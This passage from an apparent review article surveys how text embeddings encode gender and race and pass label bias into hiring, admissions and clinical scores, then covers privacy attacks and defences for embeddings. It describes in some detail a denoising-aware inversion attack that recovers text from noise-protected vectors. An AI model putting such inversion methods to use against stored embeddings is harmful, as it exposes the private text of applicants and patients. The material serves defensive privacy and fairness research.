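A system that reads the whole text can do better. In a test on 34 recent research papers, reported in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 12% of the papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the main text. Style doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the main text also contains more detail about the subject. An embedding would have kept only part of the information the model read.

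Topic therefore probably explains much, but not all, of what a probe finds in general-purpose embeddings. The studies of style test authorship and linguistic features. None of these results shows how well a probe could predict gender or race from a commercial encoder's vectors when topic is held constant.

### Résumés that differ only in the name

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave the same careers to people with different names. They combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half men's and half women's, half German and half Turkish. Several language models each wrote a résumé for all 1,200 combinations. Each profile's qualifications stayed the same across names, so only the name could cause systematic differences.

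The researchers then removed the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. They trained a linear classifier on word counts and tested it on profiles it had not seen. Its AUC for gender was 0.900 on résumés written by ChatGPT, 0.915 on those by Gemini and 0.754 on those by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. For ethnicity, the AUC was between 0.499 and 0.540, close to chance.

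Much of the gender signal came from a few words. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. For men, ChatGPT more often used *Fachmann*, which the cleaning step had merged with its female form, and Gemini more often used *Profi*. A recruiter would be unlikely to notice the pattern, and differences in qualifications cannot explain it.

This is strong evidence that a gender signal unrelated to topic can survive anonymisation. It is weaker evidence about embeddings, because the classifier counted words and language models wrote the texts. An encoder might give *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* nearly the same vector, since they mean nearly the same thing. People writing their own résumés may also signal gender in different ways.

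Leininger and colleagues warn that recoverable information is not direct evidence of discrimination. A screening system that used only certificates would give all 40 versions of a profile the same score, even if a classifier could easily sort them by gender. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* supports this distinction with synthetic tests in which probes extracted properties the model's task did not require. In Isley and colleagues' formula, too, a gender signal leads a scoring model to inherit bias only if past evaluators favoured one gender.

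## How demographic signals in embeddings affect scores and selections

Deleting the gender column from a table of applicants does not help if a text column still reveals gender. Suppose Amina's agency trains a model on past ratings in which recruiters rated men one point higher than equally good women. The agency deletes the gender column but keeps an embedding of each cover letter. One of the embedding's numbers is high for 90% of the men's letters and 10% of the women's.

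If there are as many men as women, applicants with a high number received 0.9 undeserved points on average, and applicants with a low number received 0.1. A model that fits the old ratings closely will therefore score an applicant whose letter has a high number 0.8 points above an equally qualified applicant whose letter has a low one. A woman whose letter has a high number also gets this bonus, while a man whose letter has a low number does not.

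Real embeddings spread such clues over hundreds of numbers, and a model can combine them. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) calls this problem proxy discrimination. Complex models often infer protected information from correlated variables while fitting the data, even if nobody intends it.

### Where a gap in scores comes from

Label bias, as in the agency's ratings, is only one possible cause. A gap can also appear when the ratings are fair but the embedding misses something relevant. Isley and colleagues show how this works for a linear model, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Let s be the average change in the embedding when someone swaps an application's female cues for male ones, and let α be the list of weights. The average change in the score is then

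s · α

With made-up values of s = (0.2, −0.1) and α = (3, 1), the male version scores 0.5 points higher. The difference would be zero if the model gave no weight to the numbers that differ between the two versions. But in the earlier example of women with more public service experience, weighting those numbers would make the model more accurate.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell these causes apart. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that penalised résumés containing the word "women's", and most people blamed biased hiring records. Isley and colleagues point out that a model could have learned the same penalty from fair records if it lacked job-relevant features correlated with gender.

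Even without any ratings, associations that the encoder learned from its training text can cause a gap. For example, an agency might rank résumés by their cosine similarity to an advert, without using past decisions. If the encoder places engineering adverts closer to résumés with men's names, men will rank higher. Collecting fairer ratings would not help, but changing the encoder or removing the names might.

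### An admissions experiment with bias of a known size

Isley and colleagues studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and most scores fell between 10 and 17. The researchers embedded the résumés, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts separately with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They kept the first 250 numbers for each type of document and added some structured data, but left out gender. This gave about 1,000 features per applicant.

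They treated the officers' scores as the truth, then corrupted them by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount, which added a gap of 2b. They trained ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small, to predict the corrupted scores.

To test the model, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application. Language models marked every pronoun, title, family role and gendered organisation that referred to the applicant, and software filled in the male or female form. Each version also used the name of a past applicant of that gender from the same country, so that the swap did not change the applicant's apparent nationality. Audit bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

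The size of the audit bias follows in three steps:

1. The best prediction of a corrupted score is the best prediction of the true score plus the best prediction of the corruption.
2. The model does not know an applicant's gender. At most, the features give it a probability p that the applicant is a man. Its best prediction of the corruption is b × p − b × (1 − p), which equals 2bp − b.
3. Swapping female cues for male ones raises p by some average amount Δ. The −b appears in both versions and cancels out, leaving a difference of 2bΔ.

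Adding the baseline, which is the audit bias of a model trained on the true scores, gives

audit bias = baseline + 2b × Δ

The second step assumes that the corruption depends on gender and nothing else in the application, which was true here because the researchers created it that way.

The estimated Δ was 0.91, so changing the cues almost completely changed the gender that the features suggested. A separate model predicted gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. The baseline was −0.64, so a model trained on the true scores slightly favoured women.

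| Average advantage b | Gap added to the scores (2b) | Predicted audit bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | about 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.64 + 1.82 = 1.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 3.91 |

The measured audit bias broadly followed these predictions. The baseline had a margin of error of 0.56, so the 1.18 is uncertain by about the same amount. In the second row (b = 0.35), two errors cancelled out, so an auditor who found no audit bias would have missed that the scores favoured men by 0.7 points.

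A probe predicted gender from the embeddings of the open encoder mxbai-embed-large-v1 almost as well as from OpenAI's, with an AUC of 98.2%, but Δ was only 0.67. At b = 1, the open encoder would pass on 1.34 points of the two-point gap, compared with 1.82 for OpenAI's. Two encoders can therefore transmit quite different amounts of bias even when a probe's AUC is nearly perfect for both.

### Who gets in

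Isley and colleagues imagined a programme that admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, or about 220 people. As b rose, women's share of those admitted fell steeply, and at b = 2.5 almost no women got in. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because the model replaced better-qualified women with less-qualified men.

An advantage of 2.5 is extreme because it adds a five-point gap to a scale on which most applicants are within seven points of one another. But selection magnifies smaller gaps too, since many applicants score close to the cut-off, where one point can decide whether they are selected.

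The pattern was similar when the researchers added an advantage to white applicants' scores instead of men's. The embeddings predicted race with an AUC of 91.9%, and models trained on the corrupted scores admitted fewer non-white applicants as the advantage grew. This test covered only domestic applicants and did not measure audit bias, because the researchers had not made versions of the applications with different racial cues.

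### Four remedies and what they cost

Isley and colleagues compared four ways to stop a model from inheriting bias.

| Remedy | What changes | Audit bias | Main cost in this experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalisation | Every feature is made uncorrelated with gender | Moderate | Lower-scoring class than with rubric features |
| Redaction | Gender cues are removed before embedding | Zero by design | Subtler signs of gender remain (AUC 81.3%) |
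| Marginalisation | The male and female versions' scores are averaged | Zero by design | Takes away points that women had earned |
| Rubric features | Scores on 396 expert-chosen measures replace the embeddings | Close to zero | Much expert work, and the weights can still be biased |

If 60% of applicants are women but women submitted 70% of the strongest applications, complete orthogonalisation would still give them about 60% of the places. The method also left some audit bias. Features that are uncorrelated with gender among real applicants can still change when someone swaps the gender cues in an application.

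Redaction removes names and replaces "he" or "she" with "they". This makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so the audit bias must be zero. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3%. It could use the same cues, which might include word choice or activities, to reproduce the bias in the scores. Zero audit bias shows only that the model does not react to the cues the auditor swapped.

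Marginalisation scores both versions of an application and averages the results. Suppose a model trained on fair scores gives an applicant 13.00 as a man and 13.64 as a woman, a gap equal to the baseline in this experiment. With equal weights, both versions receive 13.32, so a woman loses 0.32 points and a man gains 0.32. That would be reasonable if the gap were unjustified, but here it seems to have been a proxy for real strengths that the embeddings missed. After Isley and colleagues adjusted for the rubric features, they found no significant difference between men's and women's actual scores. Averaging removed the audit bias, but the resulting class had fewer women and weaker academic preparation than the one the rubric model chose.

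Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to define 396 rubric features, such as calculus grades, seniority at work and the strength of each recommendation. Of these features, 335 came from transcripts. A language model then filled in the values for each applicant. Gender was hard to predict from the features, with an AUC of 61.7%, and audit bias stayed near zero at every value of b. Models using these features admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores.

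Adding the general embeddings back improved predictions of the corrupted scores but worsened predictions of the true scores. An employer who has only the corrupted scores would see accuracy improve and might choose the more biased model.

The rubric's success is partly circular. The researchers built it from the scoring guide that officers used to produce the "true" scores, so its features were bound to predict those scores well. The result is more convincing because it also held for a different outcome, first-year grades in quantitative courses. For students who had enrolled in 2024, the researchers corrupted these grades instead of admissions scores. The rubric models still selected students with higher real grades, and the share of women among those selected changed much less as the bias grew.

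The rubric showed a clear limit when Isley and colleagues added an advantage for applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models again showed almost no audit bias and admitted more women than models based on embeddings. But because degree subject is a legitimate entry in the rubric, the rubric models learned to overvalue those subjects directly. As the advantage grew, the classes they chose eventually had lower true scores than those chosen from embeddings.

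### Nine encoders and 24,000 synthetic CVs

The admissions study used two encoders, while *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compared nine, from the older word vectors fastText and GloVe to OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models. The researchers wanted to know whether a company could train a model to ignore gender instead of removing gendered words from its text.

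Their data came from FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each has measures of education, experience and other competencies, a short biography, an unbiased score and a gender-biased score. The models learned from the biased scores, as an employer's model usually would. The researchers kept the unbiased scores to identify the 100 highest-scoring applicants in a test group of 4,800. Recall is the share of those applicants that a model put in its own top 100, and the gap is the difference between men's recall and women's.

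The model identified 98% of the deserving men and 41% of the deserving women when it used fastText embeddings of the original biographies. All nine encoders produced large gaps.

| Training text and method | Recall gap across the nine encoders | Places in the top 100 for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 0.486–0.627 | 19–25 |
| Original biographies, adversarial training | 0.190–0.486 | 26–41 |
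| Gender terms removed | 0.089–0.209 | 40–48 |
| Gender terms removed, adversarial training | 0.111–0.252 | 39–47 |

The adversarial training resembles the method that Liu and colleagues used on hospital notes, except that the model learns to predict scores instead of writing summaries. It reduced the gap for every encoder, but removing names, pronouns and titles from the text worked better for all except GloVe. Compared with removing the terms alone, doing both narrowed the gap for five encoders and widened it for four.

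Removing gender terms also helped the models find good applicants. The average of men's and women's recall rose from a range of 0.625–0.714 to 0.712–0.782. The models' scores had moved away from the biased training scores and closer to the unbiased ones.

Even so, the text without gender terms carried information about gender. A classifier given the embeddings and the competency measures predicted gender correctly 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, down from at least 96.9% before the terms were removed. After the removal, gender was easiest to predict with OpenAI's larger encoder, which had a gap of 0.151, and hardest with FastText, which had a larger gap of 0.190. Here too, the classifier's accuracy was a poor predictor of the effect on selection.

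Small differences between encoders mean little in these results. The recall figures imply about 50 deserving applicants of each gender, so one person changes a group's recall by two percentage points. The researchers also tested each final model only once. They chose every model's settings partly for fairness, so an employer who cared only about accuracy could get larger gaps on the original text. The synthetic CVs, however, may make the cleaning step look more effective than it would be on real ones, which contain more varied clues that simple cleaning would miss.

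### Résumé ranking without past decisions

When a system ranks résumés only by similarity, any preference must come from the encoder or the texts. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested this kind of ranking with 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put different first names at the top of each résumé and gave everyone the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. Three open encoders, all based on the language model Mistral-7B, ranked the résumés. For each job, the researchers took the 10% of résumés most similar to the description and checked whether some groups appeared significantly more often than others.

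| Names compared | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Male and female | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White male and Black male | 100% | 0% |
| White female and Black female | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black female and Black male | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White female and White male | 25.9% | 18.5% |

Black men did worst, and looking at race and gender separately would have hidden how badly they did. But the percentages measure how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. With this many résumés, even a small difference can be significant.

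The result for race also depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan chose. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of web text as the Black men's names, roughly the ratio of the two groups in the US population. When they used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, and the encoders favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

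So the encoders' scores may have depended partly on how common a name was, and the 85.1% cannot be read as a measure of racial preference alone. An applicant called Latisha would still be at a disadvantage against one called John, because their names differ in frequency outside the experiment too.

Names affect embeddings even when they are irrelevant to the text. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares three stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same, and in the third, Alejandro eats the bird. Thirteen of 14 encoders, including three from OpenAI and Voyage AI, gave more similar embeddings to the two stories about Alejandro than to the two in which the bird is fed. The researchers also took many film plots and made 20 versions of each, changing only the names of people and countries. The average similarity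 between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the encoder. It would be 1 for an encoder that ignored names.

These figures do not show how far a name would move a résumé in a ranking, because two versions of a résumé can differ from each other and still be equally close to a job advert. But small changes in closeness can affect a ranking. In Wilson and Caliskan's data, résumés from the right occupation were on average only 0.044 closer to the job description than résumés from other occupations.

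A test by a staffing company found much weaker effects. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had language models write 100 résumés without identity cues and then add cues about gender, age, residence, language or disability. A fine-tuned encoder ranked the résumés for five jobs. For every cue, changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the researchers' tolerances. Two ranking measures gave borderline results, but one was for the neutral résumés, so identity cues could not have caused it.

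The two studies may disagree because their systems prepare text differently. Wilson and Caliskan embedded the name and résumé together, while the ManpowerGroup team's system first reorganises each résumé with a language model, which may drop much of the identity information. ManpowerGroup also used a small set of artificial résumés to test a method it might use itself. The result is encouraging for that kind of pipeline but provides little evidence about embeddings of raw résumés.

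Training on real recruitment records can add to any bias already in the encoder. *ConFit v2* (2025), which describes a system for matching résumés to jobs, reports an experiment that restored gender information previously removed from résumés. Training with this information widened the gap between men and women in the rankings by about 10%, although only about 15% of the résumés stated a gender. The paper suggests that the training data may be responsible, since 72% of the training résumés came from men. A different method of choosing wrong answers for training reduced the increase to about 6%.

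### Why associations in the encoder are hard to interpret

Researchers often try to measure an encoder's bias without a selection task. In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) tested whether nine models placed occupations closer to female or male words. Most linked nurses with women and managers with men, but the results depended on the model and the words used. Meta's Llama 2 placed every occupation tested closer to the female words. Cohere's encoder placed "lawyer" closer to "man" than to "woman", but also closer to "girl" than to "boy".

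In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) used longer texts, comparing men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions and treating lower similarity as a sign of more bias. For one open encoder, average similarity fell from 0.776 to 0.599 after it was trained to imitate another model's outputs, a highly significant difference. But the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed when Yadav shifted all the embeddings to have an average of zero or removed the directions in which they varied most. The training may mostly have changed how spread out the embeddings were.

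Yadav also found that an earlier version of her analysis had reported overwhelming statistical evidence for a difference of 0.0046. It had compared every man's biography with every woman's and treated the hundreds of millions of pairs as independent, although they came from far fewer people. Tests like these can reveal something odd about an encoder, but an employer needs to know how the encoder affects the people being ranked.

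The direction of any effect also needs testing. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 13 generative language models, which answered yes or no about candidates and did not use embeddings. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, and two models showed no detectable difference. A company that corrects for an assumed preference for men could therefore worsen a bias against men.

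### Race in clinical notes

Similar concerns arise when a hospital uses patients' notes to recommend treatment. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed every explicit mention of race from nursing notes from two large US hospitals. Their models could still tell Black patients from White ones, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78. When 42 doctors tried with ten notes each, they were right 54% of the time and usually said they were guessing. A doctor reviewing such a model's recommendations would probably not notice that it was using race.

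Some clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease. Others may reflect unequal care. For example, words for bruising and redness predicted that a patient was White, perhaps because nurses miss these signs on darker skin.

To see whether this information could affect treatment, Adam and colleagues combined the real notes with invented treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment. In the invented decisions, doctors treated White patients with the condition more often than Black patients with it. They then trained a model on these decisions, giving it the notes and the condition but not the patients' race.

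When the gap in treatment was 10 percentage points, the model recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients. When the gap was 30 points, it recommended treatment nearly 10 points less often. The model passed on roughly a third of the bias, compared with about nine-tenths in the admissions study. The two measures differ, but the lower share fits the formula, because these notes revealed race far less reliably than the applications revealed gender.

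This model used word counts, not embeddings. An embedding might lose some of the clues or make them easier to combine, so the one-third figure is not an estimate for embedded notes. The experiment does support the general mechanism, and the treatment disparities it simulates are well documented. For example, Adam and colleagues cite research in which Black patients in emergency departments were about 30% less likely than White patients to receive pain relief for acute pain.

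### Little real evidence from insurance and credit

In *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) used real French motor insurance data to predict how often policyholders would claim. They turned each person's details, such as age, region and vehicle, into a short description and embedded it. The embeddings predicted claims better than a standard actuarial model, especially when there were few policies to learn from.

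The researchers also added protected attributes to the descriptions to see whether this changed the predictions. The predictions changed whenever a description included a field outside the usual template, whatever the field contained. So a price change after adding "female" would not show that the system treated women differently, because an irrelevant addition could also have changed the price. A fair test would compare the effect of adding "female" with the effect of adding irrelevant fields. The study does not show whether free text about real customers carries demographic signals into their premiums.

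That question will matter more as insurers embed more text. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) describes how insurers could use embeddings of claim notes to predict costs, and warns that richer data can reveal private information and change who has access to insurance.

There appears to be no published test of whether demographic signals in text embeddings change decisions on real loan applications. Koloski and colleagues experimented with German credit data but measured only how accurate the predictions were.

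### When an encoded attribute makes a decision unfair

An embedding that reveals gender makes a decision unfair to women only if the model gives weight to the part that reveals gender and the resulting difference in scores is unjustified. Label bias can cause both, because a model trained to reproduce unfair ratings can predict them more accurately by using gender. This is why near-perfect encoding was so damaging in the admissions experiment once the scores were corrupted.

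The inference fails when the signal doesn't improve the model's predictions. Suppose Amina's agency trains on fair ratings and already has every relevant qualification in its table. Gender then adds nothing to the predictions, however clearly the cover letters reveal it. A difference in scores can also be deserved. If women in one year's pool have better grades, a fair model will score them higher on average, so its scores will also carry some information about gender.

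Decisions can also be unfair when gender is barely encoded. The rubric features revealed little about gender, but the model still learned to overvalue male-dominated degree subjects. Removing the signal can also create unfairness, as it did when marginalisation took away points that women had earned. A probe that finds no gender signal therefore does not show that a system's decisions are fair.

All the experiments that measured inherited bias used artificial bias, so they do not show how much bias real ratings contain. The admissions officers' scores may have had little, since men scored only 0.17 points higher than women after adjusting for the rubric (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). That estimate would miss any bias that had already affected the rubric's inputs, such as recommendation letters that undersold women.

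Artificial bias is also simpler than real bias. Isley and colleagues changed every score without regard to the rest of the application, whereas a real recruiter might treat most women fairly but mark down those who mention a career break. The formula would then no longer hold, because the bias would depend on the text as well as on gender. A model could learn to penalise career breaks without detecting gender at all, and swapping names and pronouns would not expose this bias.

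To find such bias, an employer needs an outcome that does not depend on the original evaluators, such as the first-year grades in the admissions study, though even those grades exist only for applicants the evaluators admitted.

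## Removing personal information from embeddings

A company can try to stop people from recovering the original text from a vector, or from inferring a fact such as gender. These aims need different methods. Removing every sign of gender from the vector of Amina's letter would leave most of its wording recoverable, and someone might still infer her gender from a vector too scrambled to reconstruct her sentences. Either way, the vector must stay useful for search or scoring.

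### Adding noise to stop text recovery

The simplest defence adds a small random number to every position of the vector before the company stores or shares it:

e′ = e + σ · n

Here n is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise.

Noise can hurt an attacker much more than it hurts a search. At σ = 0.01, the noise in a vector of 768 numbers has a length of about 0.28, more than a quarter of the length of a normalised vector. But a search only compares the vector with a query, and the noise in the direction of any one query is usually about 0.01, so a similarity of 0.80 might become 0.79 or 0.81. Vec2text's corrector uses all 768 numbers, so all of the noise affects it.

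"Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text", the paper that introduced vec2text, tested this on GTR-base with texts of up to 32 tokens. It measured search quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Noise (σ) | Search quality (nDCG@10) | Recovered text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
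| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Random changes of 0.01 to the embeddings cut the attack's score by 87% and the search score by 2%. At 0.1, neither the attack nor search worked. Ranking applicants may tolerate less noise than these searches, because résumés can differ so little in similarity to a job description that random changes of 0.01 would reorder them.

Seputis and colleagues repeated the noise test on five of the original search collections and found the same pattern, again with the best balance at a noise level of 0.01. They also tried quantisation, which rounds each number in the vector to one of about 250 levels so that it fits into 8 bits. This changed search quality by at most 0.005, while BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on Quora questions.

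Rounding needs no tuning, which makes it easier to deploy than adding noise. But an embedding of 768 numbers at 8 bits each still takes up 768 bytes, far more than a sentence needs, so most of the information about the text probably survives. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the rounding could train a model to compensate for it.

### An attack that expects the noise

Both teams tested noise with attack models trained on clean vectors. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack built for noisy vectors. The attacker can send texts to the protected encoder but gets back only noisy vectors. The attacker also knows what type of noise the company uses and can estimate its strength by embedding the same text repeatedly. With ten repeats, the estimate typically has an error of less than 1%.

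Noise causes two problems for vec2text. It subtracts the guess's vector from the stolen one, and here both contain noise, so the noise in the difference has a length of about 0.39 instead of 0.28. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, and the corrector increasingly responds to noise. The new attack removes some of the noise first:

1. The attacker trains a denoiser, a small network that estimates the clean vector from the noisy one.
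2. They train a language model to turn denoised vectors into text.
3. They train the two together, so that the denoiser preserves the details that matter for wording.
4. They train a corrector that compares the denoised stolen vector with the denoised vector of each guess.

Training a denoiser normally requires clean vectors to compare its output with. Wang and colleagues avoid this with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a result from statistics:

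‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

Here y is the noisy vector, h(y) is the denoised one, d is the number of positions, and div h(y) measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. On average, this expression equals the squared distance between the denoised vector and the clean vector, which the attacker never sees. If the denoiser changes nothing, the first term is 0 and div h(y) is d, so the estimate is dσ², the average squared length of the noise.

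The researchers trained the attack on up to seven million web passages, encyclopedia passages and community answers. They tested it at σ = 0.01 on texts cut to 32 tokens, with two open encoders.

| Attack | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: F1 | GTE-base: BLEU | GTE-base: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text on clean vectors | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, used on noisy ones | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
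| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
| New attack on noisy vectors | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |

The new attack regained most of the accuracy lost to the noise, even though the denoiser alone removed only 29% of the squared error on GTR-base and 24% on GTE-base. It also worked at noise levels it had not been trained on. On GTR-base, BLEU was 49.3 at σ = 0.005, 46.3 at 0.015 and 39.7 at 0.02, so varying the noise slightly between vectors would not help much. On medical exam questions, which were not in the training data, the attack scored 48.7, compared with 17.4 for vec2text trained on noisy vectors.

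Wang and colleagues also restricted the attacker by not allowing them to embed the same text repeatedly and average the results, which would have given nearly clean vectors for all their own guesses. With an open encoder such as GTR-base, a thief could download it and compute clean vectors. However, the study measured shared words and phrases, so it does not show how often the attack recovers a whole text or a surname exactly.

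A company that tested its noise by retraining vec2text on noisy vectors (the third row of the table) would have seen BLEU rise only from 13.5 to 19.2, and might have concluded that the noise worked even against an informed attacker. Other defences tested only against older attacks, or simple retrainings of them, may therefore be much weaker than they look. Stronger noise might still help, but these studies did not test levels between 0.02 and 0.1, and search fails completely by 0.1.

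### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy replaces this contest between defences and attacks with a mathematical limit. In its local form, which suits a company that releases one vector per text, a random procedure M that turns texts into vectors must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for every pair of texts x and x′ and every set S of possible vectors. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely for Amina's letter as for Piotr's. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is hardly a limit at all.

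Differential privacy's guarantee covers attributes as well as wording. It holds against every attacker, including one with a denoiser, because nothing done to the vector after the noise is added can weaken it. But each further vector about the same person weakens the protection, and the guarantee does not cover other data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that differential privacy also permits inferences about a person that follow from patterns in the population. If most nurses are women, a database that lists Amina as a nurse still suggests that she is a woman. Developers can also use differential privacy while training an encoder, but that protects the people in the training data, not someone whose letter the finished encoder embeds.

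The usual noise of 0.01 is far too weak to give such a guarantee. A thief who knows that a noisy vector belongs to one of two texts can pick the text whose clean vector is closer. This guess is right with probability Φ(D / 2σ), where D is the distance between the two clean vectors, σ is the noise level and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For normalised vectors with a similarity of 0.999, D is about 0.045 and the thief is right about 99% of the time. To hide the difference between any two texts, the noise would have to be far stronger than the 0.1 that made search useless.

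A weaker version of the guarantee lets the limit rise with the distance between the texts. It can make two nurses' letters hard to tell apart while still revealing that both are about nursing. The vector stays more useful, but the deployer has to decide which differences to hide.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024; not the team that audited vectors of hospital notes) tested two existing methods of differential privacy in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*. On short texts labelled as positive or negative and embedded with a T5 encoder, the methods cut the F1 score of a text recovery attack from 94% to 9% and 7%. But they did so by destroying most of what made the vectors useful. The accuracy of a classifier that judged the texts as positive or negative fell from 94% to 61% and 55%, and guessing would score about 50%.

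### Eguard, a trained defence

Liu, Yao and colleagues propose a trained alternative called Eguard. It passes each embedding through a transformer that outputs a new vector of the same length. Training has two goals. The new vector should share as little information as possible with the text, and it should still work for a chosen task. They measure shared information as mutual information:

I(x; e′) = H(x) − H(x | e′)

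H(x) is the uncertainty about the text before someone sees the vector, and H(x | e′) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A second network first compresses each text into a list of numbers that the calculation can use. The published equations maximise this quantity, but the accompanying explanation describes reducing it, so the exact training goal is unclear.

Liu, Yao and colleagues report that Eguard cut the attack's F1 from between 82% and 99% to between 3% and 6% on four open encoders and four tasks, and to about 5% or less on three OpenAI encoders. Accuracy on the chosen tasks barely changed. They also tested attackers who had access to the defence. One trained on Eguard's output and reached an F1 of about 6%. Another trained a network to undo the transformation and recovered fewer than 8% of the tokens.

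One of their results casts doubt on these figures. In one of the four tasks, a decoder wrote summaries from the vector alone. Summaries from protected T5 vectors scored 38.3 for word overlap with the reference summaries, compared with 39.6 for unprotected ones. If a decoder can write nearly as good a summary, the protected vector still reveals what the text is about. An attacker with access to the defence could train such a decoder too. The low F1 scores therefore show that the tested attacks failed, but they do not show that the information is gone.

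Eguard also protected vectors less well, and reduced their usefulness more, when the researchers used it on an encoder it had not been trained on. A company that uses one set of vectors for search, recommendations and fraud detection would have to train Eguard for all three uses in advance.

### Secret transformations and private retrieval

Another approach is to change all vectors with a secret known only to their owner. The simplest version multiplies every vector by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that normalising undoes this. If the secret number is 5, Amina's vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes (4, 3, 0), and dividing by its length gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) again.

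A secret rotation is harder to undo because it changes the direction of every vector. It keeps all the similarities between vectors, so search still works. But vec2vec and mini-vec2vec use these similarities to match an unknown encoder's vectors with a known encoder's. A thief with a few hundred to a few thousand leaked pairs of texts and vectors could also calculate the rotation directly, as ALGEN does for an unknown encoder. A secret rotation therefore offers about as much protection as a secret encoder.

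Homomorphic encryption offers stronger protection. It lets a server calculate similarities between vectors without decrypting them, so neither the database host nor a thief can read them without the key. However, it slows search and does not protect against the deployer, who holds the key and can still feed the vectors into a scoring model.

Feng and colleagues propose replacing the document's vector with embeddings of questions that the document could answer. In their method, SHAQ, a language model writes many of these "shadow queries". SHAQ then sorts them into clusters, picks one from each and stores the embeddings of the chosen questions in random order. A search finds the document if the user's query resembles one of the stored questions. For Amina's letter, a shadow query might be "Who has experience of nursing children in hospital?"

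An attack on these vectors recovers a question instead of the letter. Using vec2text, the researchers recovered an average of 27% of the documents' words, measured by ROUGE-1, which scores shared single words. The figure rose to 34% when the attacker knew the defence in full. They report that search worked about as well as in an unprotected system. However, the method hides a document's exact wording better than its subject, because a question can reveal the sensitive fact. A thief who recovers "What dose of insulin does this patient take?" learns about the diabetes without seeing the patient's record. Shadow queries are also short, and vec2text recovers short text best.

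### Removing an attribute by making group averages equal

Noise that hardly affects search should hardly affect a linear probe either, because the probe's weighted sum is the same kind of calculation as a similarity. Random changes of about 0.01 make little difference to that sum. To hide gender, a company has to find the part of the vector that carries gender and remove it, which is called concept erasure.

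The usual goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear model can use the vectors to predict the attribute better than a constant guess would. This is true exactly when both groups have the same average vector, as He and colleagues explain. A linear model's average score for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so groups with the same average vector get the same average score.

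LEACE, a widely used eraser, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(E) = E − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (E − μ)

E is the original vector, μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average from the vector and rescales the result so that the data vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the part that lies along the difference between the groups. Finally, the formula reverses the rescaling of that part and subtracts it from the original vector.

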